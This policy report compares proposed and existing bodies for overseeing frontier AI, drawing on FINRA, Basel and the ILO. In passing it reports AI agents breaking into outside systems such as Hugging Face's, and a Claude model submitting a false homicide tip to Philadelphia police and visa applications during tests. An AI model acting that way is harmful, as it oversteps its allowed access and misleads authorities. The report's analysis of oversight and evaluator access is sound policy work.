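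The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its likely tasks as setting standards for pre-release tests, safety incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The authority might also specify how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. Its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself or add to the work of the Commerce Department's centre, which some of them considered under-resourced. They also had not set out any enforcement powers.

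The working group discussed several well-known people for the top posts, though it had not yet approached all of them. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that tests models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and advises the Commerce Department's centre. These people would bring expertise and some political balance. But the three companies would be choosing the people who set their standards, and Christiano already has ties to both OpenAI and the government.

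Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although the authority could include them later if their models crossed its threshold. The authority would also set that threshold, so some people in the industry fear it could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing the rules. Hassabis's July plan addressed this problem by giving open-source developers a place on the board.

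Without a federal overseer, the authority would be much weaker than the body Hassabis proposed. His version could eventually have kept a model that failed its tests out of the American market, whereas a private association can at most expel a member, which the member may welcome. The labs could still give the standards force by writing them into contracts with customers or suppliers, but they have not announced any such arrangement.

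### A federal agency

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in June for a government regulator with legal power to block unsafe models. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want the United States to set the terms and limit the rules to the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether the government alone should make the final decision. Amodei's agency could block releases from the day it began work, while Hassabis's body would have to earn that power.

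Officials hold all the seats in an agency of this kind, so voters would know whom to blame for a bad approval. This addresses much of the worry about shared responsibility. Companies and campaigners can still comment on draft rules, lobby and go to court, as they can with other American regulators.

The government would also control the experts, and the Commerce Department's centre illustrates the risk. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to the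 president could bring the centre more attention and money. A civil-society member with a right to see the centre's reports could have told the public what was in them.

OpenAI's approach in Washington builds on the same centre, and it has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Internationally, it wants a body led by the United States that includes China, with a wider membership than the democratic community Hassabis had in mind at Évian. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed both national and international standards. In the forum he described at Évian, states would be in charge and labs would supply the technical knowledge, so the public would depend on governments to pass on what it wants.

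### Standards written together, and private auditors

In Tom Wheeler's proposal for Brookings, industry and civil society would help write standards that governments enforce. This falls between the labs' private authority and Amodei's agency. Wheeler was encouraged by Évian, where the executives had suggested, perhaps unintentionally, a way for democracies to govern them, but he also called their offer self-serving.

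*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify labs that choose to take part. In return, a certified lab would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection would give labs a reason to join, but it would also make it harder for someone hurt by a certified lab's model to win compensation. The private bodies would also be competing for the business of the labs they certify, so the government would have to withdraw its authorisation from any that became too lenient.

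California has begun to build something similar. A recent state law, SB 813, allows independent verification organisations to assess AI models for safety and risk. Another, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, and the advisers behind them were mostly academics and former officials, who did not represent any group.

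Among academic designs, *The Last Vote* gives outsiders the most power. It proposes a stakeholder veto over high-risk uses of AI, which is a stronger power than any that employers or workers have at the ILO. The proposal would need a way to stop one group from blocking everything, and a government willing to enforce decisions it might have opposed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains, each company promised four layers of checks:

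- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the government's AI task force. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs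 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the accord, every company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board, so it is not an oversight body with shared seats. It improves on the commitments of July 2023 because a government can use the published dates to embarrass a company that misses them. The accord's looseness may explain its wider membership. Meta and Nvidia signed it after their chief executives had opposed a regulator.

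The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. The labs' Standards Authority could face the same problem, especially if it tried to organise the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product need a good legal basis, which a federal overseer might have helped to provide.

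Civil society has a small role in the task force. President Trump asked the task force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, as well as AI companies, for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due 120 days after the 4 October announcement, around the start of February 2027. These groups will therefore give their views after the companies have hired their auditors and chosen their controls.

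### The European Union's two panels

The EU's AI Act creates two separate bodies, an Advisory Forum for stakeholders and a Scientific Panel for independent experts. Neither has a vote on enforcement.

The Advisory Forum includes large companies, start-ups and other small firms, academics and civil society. The Act's preamble includes the "social partners", meaning employers' organisations and unions, in civil society. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Five European agencies and standards organisations, including the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, are permanent members. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints the others for two years and can extend their terms to up to four years. The forum meets at least twice a year, writes opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board requests them, and publishes an annual report.

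Unions have less say over appointments to the forum than they do at the ILO, because the Commission chooses members from stakeholders with recognised expertise and no union or charity has a right to name its own. The Commission has no obvious reason to fill the forum with allies while it can ignore the forum's advice, but it would have one if the forum were given votes.

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, whom the Commission also selects. They must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests. Unlike most advisers, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or take other action. It can fine the model's provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

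### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly made a similar split in August 2025, when it created a 40-member Scientific Panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other groups to discuss policy.

The Secretary-General held an open call for candidates for the panel and recommended a list of 40 to the General Assembly, which makes the appointments. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not direct AI governance.

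The vote raised the question of how independent the panel can be if governments approve its members. Governments could reject a list that included an awkward critic, and a Secretary-General who expects this may leave such people out. Experts who work for companies or state institutions may also worry about how their employers will react, even if the rules say they serve in a personal capacity. But because the whole Assembly decides, no single government can appoint or remove a member. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, could not stop the appointments. This protects the panel more than letting each country send its own expert would. The panel also made no policy recommendations in its first report, which probably helped its reputation for neutrality but cut some of its influence.

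The Global Dialogue is open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is planned for New York in 2027. Each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who are government representatives, and participants do not vote on a binding text. A charity can get its concern into the record, but it depends on the co-chairs to give that concern prominence and on governments to act on it.

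### An international agency, and looser coalitions

On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Finland, Norway and others have proposed an international agency, and more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call to create one, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The article also summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who suggest that countries without large labs could gain some power over them by acting together. India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others would admit to their markets only models that had passed tests and independent audits. A lab might ignore one medium-sized country, but it would be reluctant to lose all of these markets.

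This kind of agency would probably give the votes to states, as Belfield's nuclear-style inspectorate would. Civil society might find it easier to influence than a closed meeting of leaders and executives, but anyone other than states would have seats only if the founding treaty created them.

Finland and Norway have also joined a lighter arrangement that includes companies. In November they signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada, France, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes commitments to disclose models' capabilities and risks, develop common technical standards, permit some independent testing and shut systems down when they go badly wrong. The signatories wrote that no state, company or international organisation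 could manage all the risks alone. The list of signatories had no separate category for civil society, and the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It remains unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, in contrast to a US-led one. It first proposed this in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. Opening membership to every state would attract governments not invited to Évian, but it would not determine whether companies or campaign groups could take part.

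Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham will outline the plan at the G20 meeting in Florida in December. On 4 December King Charles presented principles to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at Buckingham Palace. One is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are a statement of intent with no body to back them, and they are not meant to shape future regulation.

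### Who would have a vote

The table compares the designs that are specific enough to set side by side. "Open" marks a choice that the designers have not announced.

| Body | Who sits | Who chooses them | How it decides | Powers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | Majority of independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Open | Open | Voluntary tests at first, later a condition of entering the US market | Mostly industry |
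| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Leaders still under discussion | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Open | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Industry, if it follows FINRA |
| Amodei's federal agency (proposed) | Government officials | US government | Officials decide | Can block a release | Government |
| White House accord (signed) | No joint board | Each company picks its auditor and board committee | Each company decides for itself | None over the companies | Each company pays its own costs |
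| EU Advisory Forum | Companies, academics, civil society and five permanent members | European Commission | Gives opinions | Advice only | EU |
| EU Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | European Commission | Gives advice and alerts | Can prompt an investigation | EU |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Publishes assessments | None over states or companies | UN |
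| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with other groups taking part | Governments send delegates and other groups apply | Co-chairs write a summary | None | UN |

Only *The Last Vote* would give civil society a binding vote, and no government or lab has adopted its proposal. Wheeler's plan would have civil society help write standards, while the EU's Advisory Forum and the UN's Global Dialogue let it give its views. The American task force must consult public interest groups, and a federal agency would probably take public comments on its rules. Civil society has no seat in Hassabis's board, the labs' Standards Authority as planned so far, or the company audits under the White House accord.

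Expert seats can hide this lack of accountability to the public. A professor or the head of a testing non-profit may care a great deal about the public and be willing to defy a lab, but nurses, couriers and hospital patients did not choose that person and cannot replace them the way union members can replace their leaders.

In the designs that rely on industry money, companies would pay for testers, auditors and computing power, but none of these designs includes a budget for a union or consumer group to hire its own specialists. A civil-society member without technical staff would have to rely on the labs or the government to explain test results.

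### Has anyone proposed the ILO as the model?

The leading proposals are based on institutions in other fields. Hassabis chose Wall Street's self-regulator, Amodei the aviation regulator, Belfield the nuclear inspectorate, and Wheeler the Financial Action Task Force. All four institutions check conduct against technical or financial rules and have some way to penalize non-compliance. The ILO would have been a poor fit for people who mainly wanted to test a model in the month before its release, because its treaties are slow and it has no inspectors.

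The newer arrangements have only some of the ILO's features. The EU's forum has room for employers and unions, but the Commission appoints them. The Paris call lists governments and companies together as signatories but has no voting rule. Unlike the ILO, neither gives parties outside government both a say in choosing their delegates and voting rights for those delegates.

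## Could such a body act quickly, see secret systems and enforce its decisions?

A body can assign different people to write rules and to apply them, so reviewing a model need not take as long as negotiating a rule. The ILO's three groups took four years to produce Convention No. 193, and most models would be obsolete before a vote if three groups had to negotiate each release that way. A standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed would apply existing rules and have up to 30 days to examine a model before its release.

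### Slow rules and fast decisions

A government can act quickly without rules. Two White House offices reportedly held back the general release of GPT-5.6 in June because they feared its hacking abilities, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Hashim welcomed the intervention but pointed out that officials had no defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Without one, a lab does not know what to fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating labs alike.

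*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates setting standards from supervising labs. A federal regulator would revise its minimum safety standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower them. Examiners would check labs against the current standards year-round. If a danger appeared that the standards did not cover, a senior official named in the law could immediately halt a model's development or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

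ARI gives all these powers to the government. In a three-party body, the groups could vote on the standards once or twice a year and leave the testing to permanent staff. Suppose they agree in January on the most help a model may give a novice trying to make a pathogen. In March the staff test a new model and find on day 12 that it exceeds the limit. The release is then delayed without a vote. If the groups later decide that the limit was too strict, they can change it for the next model.

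The division works less well when the results are unclear. Suppose instead that the model passes four tests and narrowly fails a fifth, which the lab says is badly designed. The groups are supposed to judge how much risk is acceptable, but if they cannot meet in time, the staff will decide for them and gain influence, much as the ILO's secretariat has. A standing committee with one member from each group could meet within a day or two. It would need a rule for deadlocks, because a lab can gain from delay if the model is released by default.

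Test results will probably often be unclear. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they may reveal little about a model's behaviour in other settings. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore recommends certifying a lab's processes and monitoring its models continuously, instead of relying on a single test. Continuous monitoring would make the 30-day review somewhat less rushed, since reviewers who had followed a model through training would already know it well. It would also cover the months when a lab uses a model internally, before a pre-release review begins.

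### What reviewers need to see

To find out whether training rewarded a model for hiding bad behaviour, an evaluator needs more than the finished model's answers to questions. The evaluator also needs earlier versions of the model, the training data, records of the model's use inside the company, and conversations with the people who built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

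Labs currently grant evaluators access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. They have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could take a valuable training method to a rival. But evaluators may need the same information to judge a model's risks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

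In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from Redwood and METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report.

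The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that worry about deterring labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) similarly argues that the independence rules published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a lab in the hope of being invited back. Probably the best argument for creating a body with a legal right of access is that it would not need an invitation.

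### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman quickly adopted the suggestion of "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The AI Evaluator Forum then published an open letter asking every frontier lab to do the same. By 22 September more than 100 experts had signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Reuters later put the number at more than 200. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) lists the letter's minimum conditions:

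- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent.
- They must have full editorial control.
- They must not accept payment that depends on what they find.
- They must have protection from retaliation.
- They must have the same access as a senior employee for the purposes of the assessment.

The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to complement other outside oversight, not replace it.

The labs were slow to accept the condition on editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

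Later that month Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for a team of six. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objected that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, on terms that Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses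 to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Another assessor, Transluce, cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

These terms come closer to meeting the letter's condition on editorial control than its condition on access. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement at least knows that something is missing. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. A lab with that power could keep an assessor away from the one engineer who knows about a problem, and the assessor and the public might never find out.

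### How security clearance can empty a seat

Some test results are too dangerous to publish. A report showing exactly how a model can break into a power company's computers would help attackers as well as regulators. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It proposes a small group of intelligence staff with security clearances, who would use their knowledge of threats to improve the tests but would not write them. The body would publish unclassified ratings, give the lab confidential findings, and keep the details of dangerous capabilities classified.

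A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified material. In the United States, the executive branch decides who receives one and generally restricts clearances to citizens. The government can therefore quietly weaken another party's seat by delaying or denying a clearance. Suppose the members must vote on whether a model's hacking ability is acceptable, and the most important test results are classified. The government's members have read them, and the lab that built the model knows what it can do. The civil-society member has been waiting nine months for a clearance and votes from a one-page summary, but the minutes still show that all three parties took part.

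A clearance would only partly solve this member's problem. A union official who read the classified results could not discuss them with the union's members, who would then struggle to judge how well the official had represented them.

Several rules could reduce the damage. Each group could nominate more than one person, so that a single clearance refusal would not leave its seat uninformed. The government could be required to decide on clearance applications by a fixed date and explain any refusal to an independent reviewer. The body could also require its unclassified ratings to contain enough information for members to vote on. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends settling the levels of secrecy before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

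The article also suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with decades of classified work, with civil-rights groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. That would add expertise to the evaluations, though the civil-rights group might have to rely on RAND's account of whatever it could not see.

### FINRA's power over its members

FINRA can punish a brokerage firm because the firm cannot simply leave. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. It inspects its members, fines them and can bar individuals from the industry. A firm it expels loses the right to do most of its business.

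The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can amend them itself. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public members, ten for industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, while the board appoints the public ones. No investors' organisation chooses the public governors, so they do not represent investors the way an ILO worker delegate represents unions. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions a concern about "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest gradually pull such a board away from the public's priorities. No government agency has a seat, so the SEC can judge the board's decisions without having voted on them.

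To give an AI body FINRA's power, Congress would have to make membership a condition of releasing a frontier model and put a federal agency in charge of the body. Courts may require the agency's oversight. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the judges thought a private organisation probably could not hold that power alone. A private AI body that ordered a lab to withdraw a model overnight could face the same challenge. This is a good reason to leave emergency orders to officials, as ARI's blueprint does. Under that blueprint, private auditors may eventually share the inspections, but only the government can impose binding consequences.

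### How international standards bind

No international body can force an American or Chinese lab to join it the way the law forces brokerages to join FINRA. International financial standards can still take effect through national regulators. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974, writes rules on matters such as how much capital banks should hold against losses. The rules have no legal force of their own, but Brookings notes that national banking regulators enforced Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis. National regulators can also delay the rules. The committee wanted the last part of Basel III to take effect in January 2023, but American regulators did not publish their draft rules until that July.

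The Financial Action Task Force's blacklist puts more pressure on countries. Officials from other countries first assess how well each country meets the task force's standards. Banks elsewhere then examine transactions with a blacklisted country more closely or refuse them, so much of the punishment comes from the market. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the blacklist in 2022, and none of the three is a major financial centre.

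A similar system for AI would let an international body write the standards while national regulators kept non-compliant models off their markets. Insurers and cloud-computing companies could add pressure by refusing to deal with labs that ignored the standards. However, a blacklist is a much weaker threat against a country that others depend on. Many businesses would find it harder to give up American AI models than banks find it to stop dealing with Myanmar. Neither of the financial bodies gives companies or civil society a vote, so they also provide no evidence on whether sharing seats with those groups would help.

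### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, made up and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

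The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. The dates below come mainly from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

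| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew about the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | Nobody at Anthropic or the police |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests | Still nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and stops the automated test | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | Anthropic and the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic contacts the White House task force and publishes a report, after the police have issued their own statement | The federal government and the public |

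The police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. A duty to notify a three-party body would have shortened only those last nine days. ARI's blueprint gives labs four business days to disclose important changes in how they automate their research. Under the same limit, Anthropic would have had to report the tip by 2 October, five days before it called the police.

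To shorten the first part, the body would have needed the power to ask questions. The tip was already in Anthropic's records when the company began its July review, but that review covered cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed the first of those break-ins the same month. An oversight body could then have asked Anthropic to search every test with live internet access, and might have learned of the tip in August. A review before release would not have helped, because the model was already on the market.

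The body would also have had to decide which incidents labs must report. Anthropic judged that the tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", so a rule covering only serious harm might have missed them. Labs would probably prefer such a rule because it would mean less work and embarrassment. A group representing victims' families might want labs to report any false statement that a model sends to the police. A government regulator could consult both groups before deciding, but on a three-party body both could vote on the rule.

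A civil-society seat would have mattered more for the incidents that stayed secret. Anthropic did not name most of the affected organisations, some of which had asked not to be named. A test model had sent 20 visa applications to one of them, the US State Department, according to a department official cited in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. A government may have good security reasons to keep such an incident secret, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. A civil-society member who could see the full list could challenge that secrecy, at least inside the body.

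On the day Anthropic published its report, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents. UA.News notes that the announcement did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. Eight days later Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, said reporting was a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory rules. A three-party body with FINRA's powers could fine a lab for a late report. A body that could only publish criticism would have added little in this case, because the Philadelphia police published their own.

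## What must be true of the parties for dialogue to work?

A seat with access to a lab's records is of little use if the person in it merely repeats the government's view. The ILO has spent a century working out what employers' and workers' organisations must be like to hold their seats properly. Some of its answers are in its constitution and others in three conventions. The *Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise Convention* (1948), or Convention No. 87, covers the right to form unions and employers' associations. The *Right to Organise and Collective Bargaining Convention* (1949), or Convention No. 98, covers interference between the two sides and negotiations over pay and conditions. The *Tripartite Consultation (International Labour Standards) Convention* (1976), or Convention No. 144, sets out how governments should consult both sides about ILO business.

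### Six conditions

Each party has to be organised, because a government cannot negotiate with a million couriers individually, even if they all have the same complaint. The constitution's rule about the most representative organisations does not help where no organisations exist. Convention No. 87 makes it easier to create them. It allows workers and employers to form organisations of their own choosing without asking permission, combine them into national federations and affiliate with international ones.

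Each party must also be free of the state and of the other parties. Under Convention No. 87, public authorities may not interfere in how a union or employers' association elects its leaders or plans its activities, and officials may not dissolve one by administrative order. Convention No. 98 forbids employers to set up a union under their own domination or to fund one to control it. Neither convention forbids a union from allying with a political party, and Convention No. 87 arguably protects that choice, because unions may decide their own programmes. A union may therefore choose close ties with a government, but the government may not impose them. Outsiders can struggle to tell whether such ties are chosen or forced, as the ILO found with delegates from Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union.

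Delegates must be able to speak for their members. Convention No. 87 lets organisations elect their representatives "in full freedom", and Convention No. 144 lets them choose who speaks for them in consultations with the government. Political scientists who study corporatism, in which a government settles economic policy with a few large federations, add that leaders must be able to keep their side of a deal. A union leader who accepts a pay freeze gives employers nothing if the members strike a week later. This requirement can conflict with democracy inside the union, since leaders may find it easiest to keep a deal when members cannot readily replace them.

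The parties' interests must conflict but leave room for a deal. Convention No. 87 defines an organisation as one that furthers and defends the interests of workers or employers, which implies that the two differ. Convention No. 98 provides for governments to promote voluntary negotiation between them, which makes sense only if both can gain. Workers may want higher pay while a factory owner wants fewer stoppages, and an agreement can give each side some of what it wants, but the two sides have little to discuss if the owner wants to abolish the union.

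A party also needs some way to hurt the others if they refuse to deal with it. Workers can strike, employers can invest elsewhere, and governments can legislate. None of the ILO texts states this condition outright, but Vogt and Mehta, in *Breathing New Life Into Organized Labor*, argue that it explains why the organisation exists. They say that mass strikes and the fear of revolution produced the bargain of 1919, and that the constitution merely ratified what workers had already won through their power. They are writing in support of unions, but the constitution's warning about unrest fits their reading.

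Members need freedom to associate and speak, as well as an independent organisation. A union can be independent of the government and still have members who are too afraid of their employer to attend a meeting. Convention No. 98 therefore protects workers against dismissal for union activity. The ILO's constitution lists freedom of association among its aims, and Convention No. 144 makes it part of the definition of a representative organisation.

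Many countries fall short of these standards. Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* lists the United States, China, India and Brazil among the countries that have not ratified Convention No. 87, although all four hold reserved government seats on the ILO's Governing Body. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) cites an annual union survey which found that 131 countries, 87 per cent of those it covered, restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025. A restriction can be mild, such as a ban on strikes by some civil servants. The ILO has continued to adopt conventions despite these shortfalls, so a three-party body can evidently do some of its work when many members do not meet every condition at home.

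### Bargaining and deliberation

In bargaining, the parties trade concessions. Suppose a frontier lab wants ten days to report an incident and a consumer group wants a two-day limit. The lab accepts four days, and in return the group agrees to keep the report confidential for a month. Neither has changed its mind about the best deadline. In deliberation, the parties try to change each other's minds by giving reasons. The consumer group might show that people could have protected themselves from a past incident if they had heard about it within two days, and the lab might conclude that ten days is too long.

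ILO Convention No. 98 promotes "voluntary negotiation", while Convention No. 144 requires only "effective consultations", after which a government can still decide as it chooses. The table shows what negotiation and consultation each seem to need in principle.

| Condition | For bargaining | For deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Each party is organised | Needed, because someone has to make the deal and keep it | Helpful, though one well-informed person can make a good argument |
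| It is free of the state and the other parties | Needed, because a government that controls a delegate is bargaining with itself | Needed, because a delegate under orders cannot admit to being persuaded |
| Delegates can speak for their members | Needed, or the members may reject the deal | Helpful, but strict instructions can prevent a delegate from changing position |
| Interests conflict but allow bargains | Needed, or the parties have nothing to trade | Not needed, since people can deliberate about a problem they share |
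| Each side can impose a cost | Needed, or the stronger side can ignore the weaker | Not needed to persuade, but sometimes needed to get a hearing |
| Members can associate and speak freely | Helpful, because leaders learn what members would accept | Needed, because people keep quiet about arguments that could get them into trouble |

Deliberation requires less of the parties, so it is easier to set up and suits advisory bodies such as the EU's forum. But a powerful party can listen and change nothing. Bargaining protects weaker parties better against this if they have something to withhold, although the result will depend on who has the most power as well as on who is right.

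### The dispute over the right to strike

ILO Convention No. 87 gives unions the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their programmes. It does not mention strikes, but the ILO's supervisory bodies gradually concluded that this right included striking. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) sets out the history. In 1952 a three-party committee, considering a complaint about Jamaica, called the right to strike an essential part of union rights. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, which examines governments' reports, suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. By 1992 it had decided that the convention covered strikes.

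Employers' representatives began to object in 1989. They disputed both the experts' interpretation and their authority to make it. Employers had helped negotiate the convention in 1948, and they did not accept that a committee of experts could add to it without their consent.

In 2012 the quarrel stopped the Conference committee from publicly questioning governments. The employers refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or a right to strike, and they could not agree with the workers on a list of countries to question. The committee examined no cases, so workers with complaints under other conventions were not heard either. Employers have only a quarter of the votes in the Conference, but they could block the questioning without winning a vote because the committee depended on the two groups to agree on its list.

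The committee later went back to questioning governments, but it has not addressed the right to strike in its conclusions on individual cases since 2012. Wolters Kluwer notes that a joint declaration in 2015 also left the legal question open. Neither side had changed its mind in more than twenty years of argument, but they had in effect made a bargain. The workers regained most of the supervisory system, and the employers kept the right to strike out of those conclusions.

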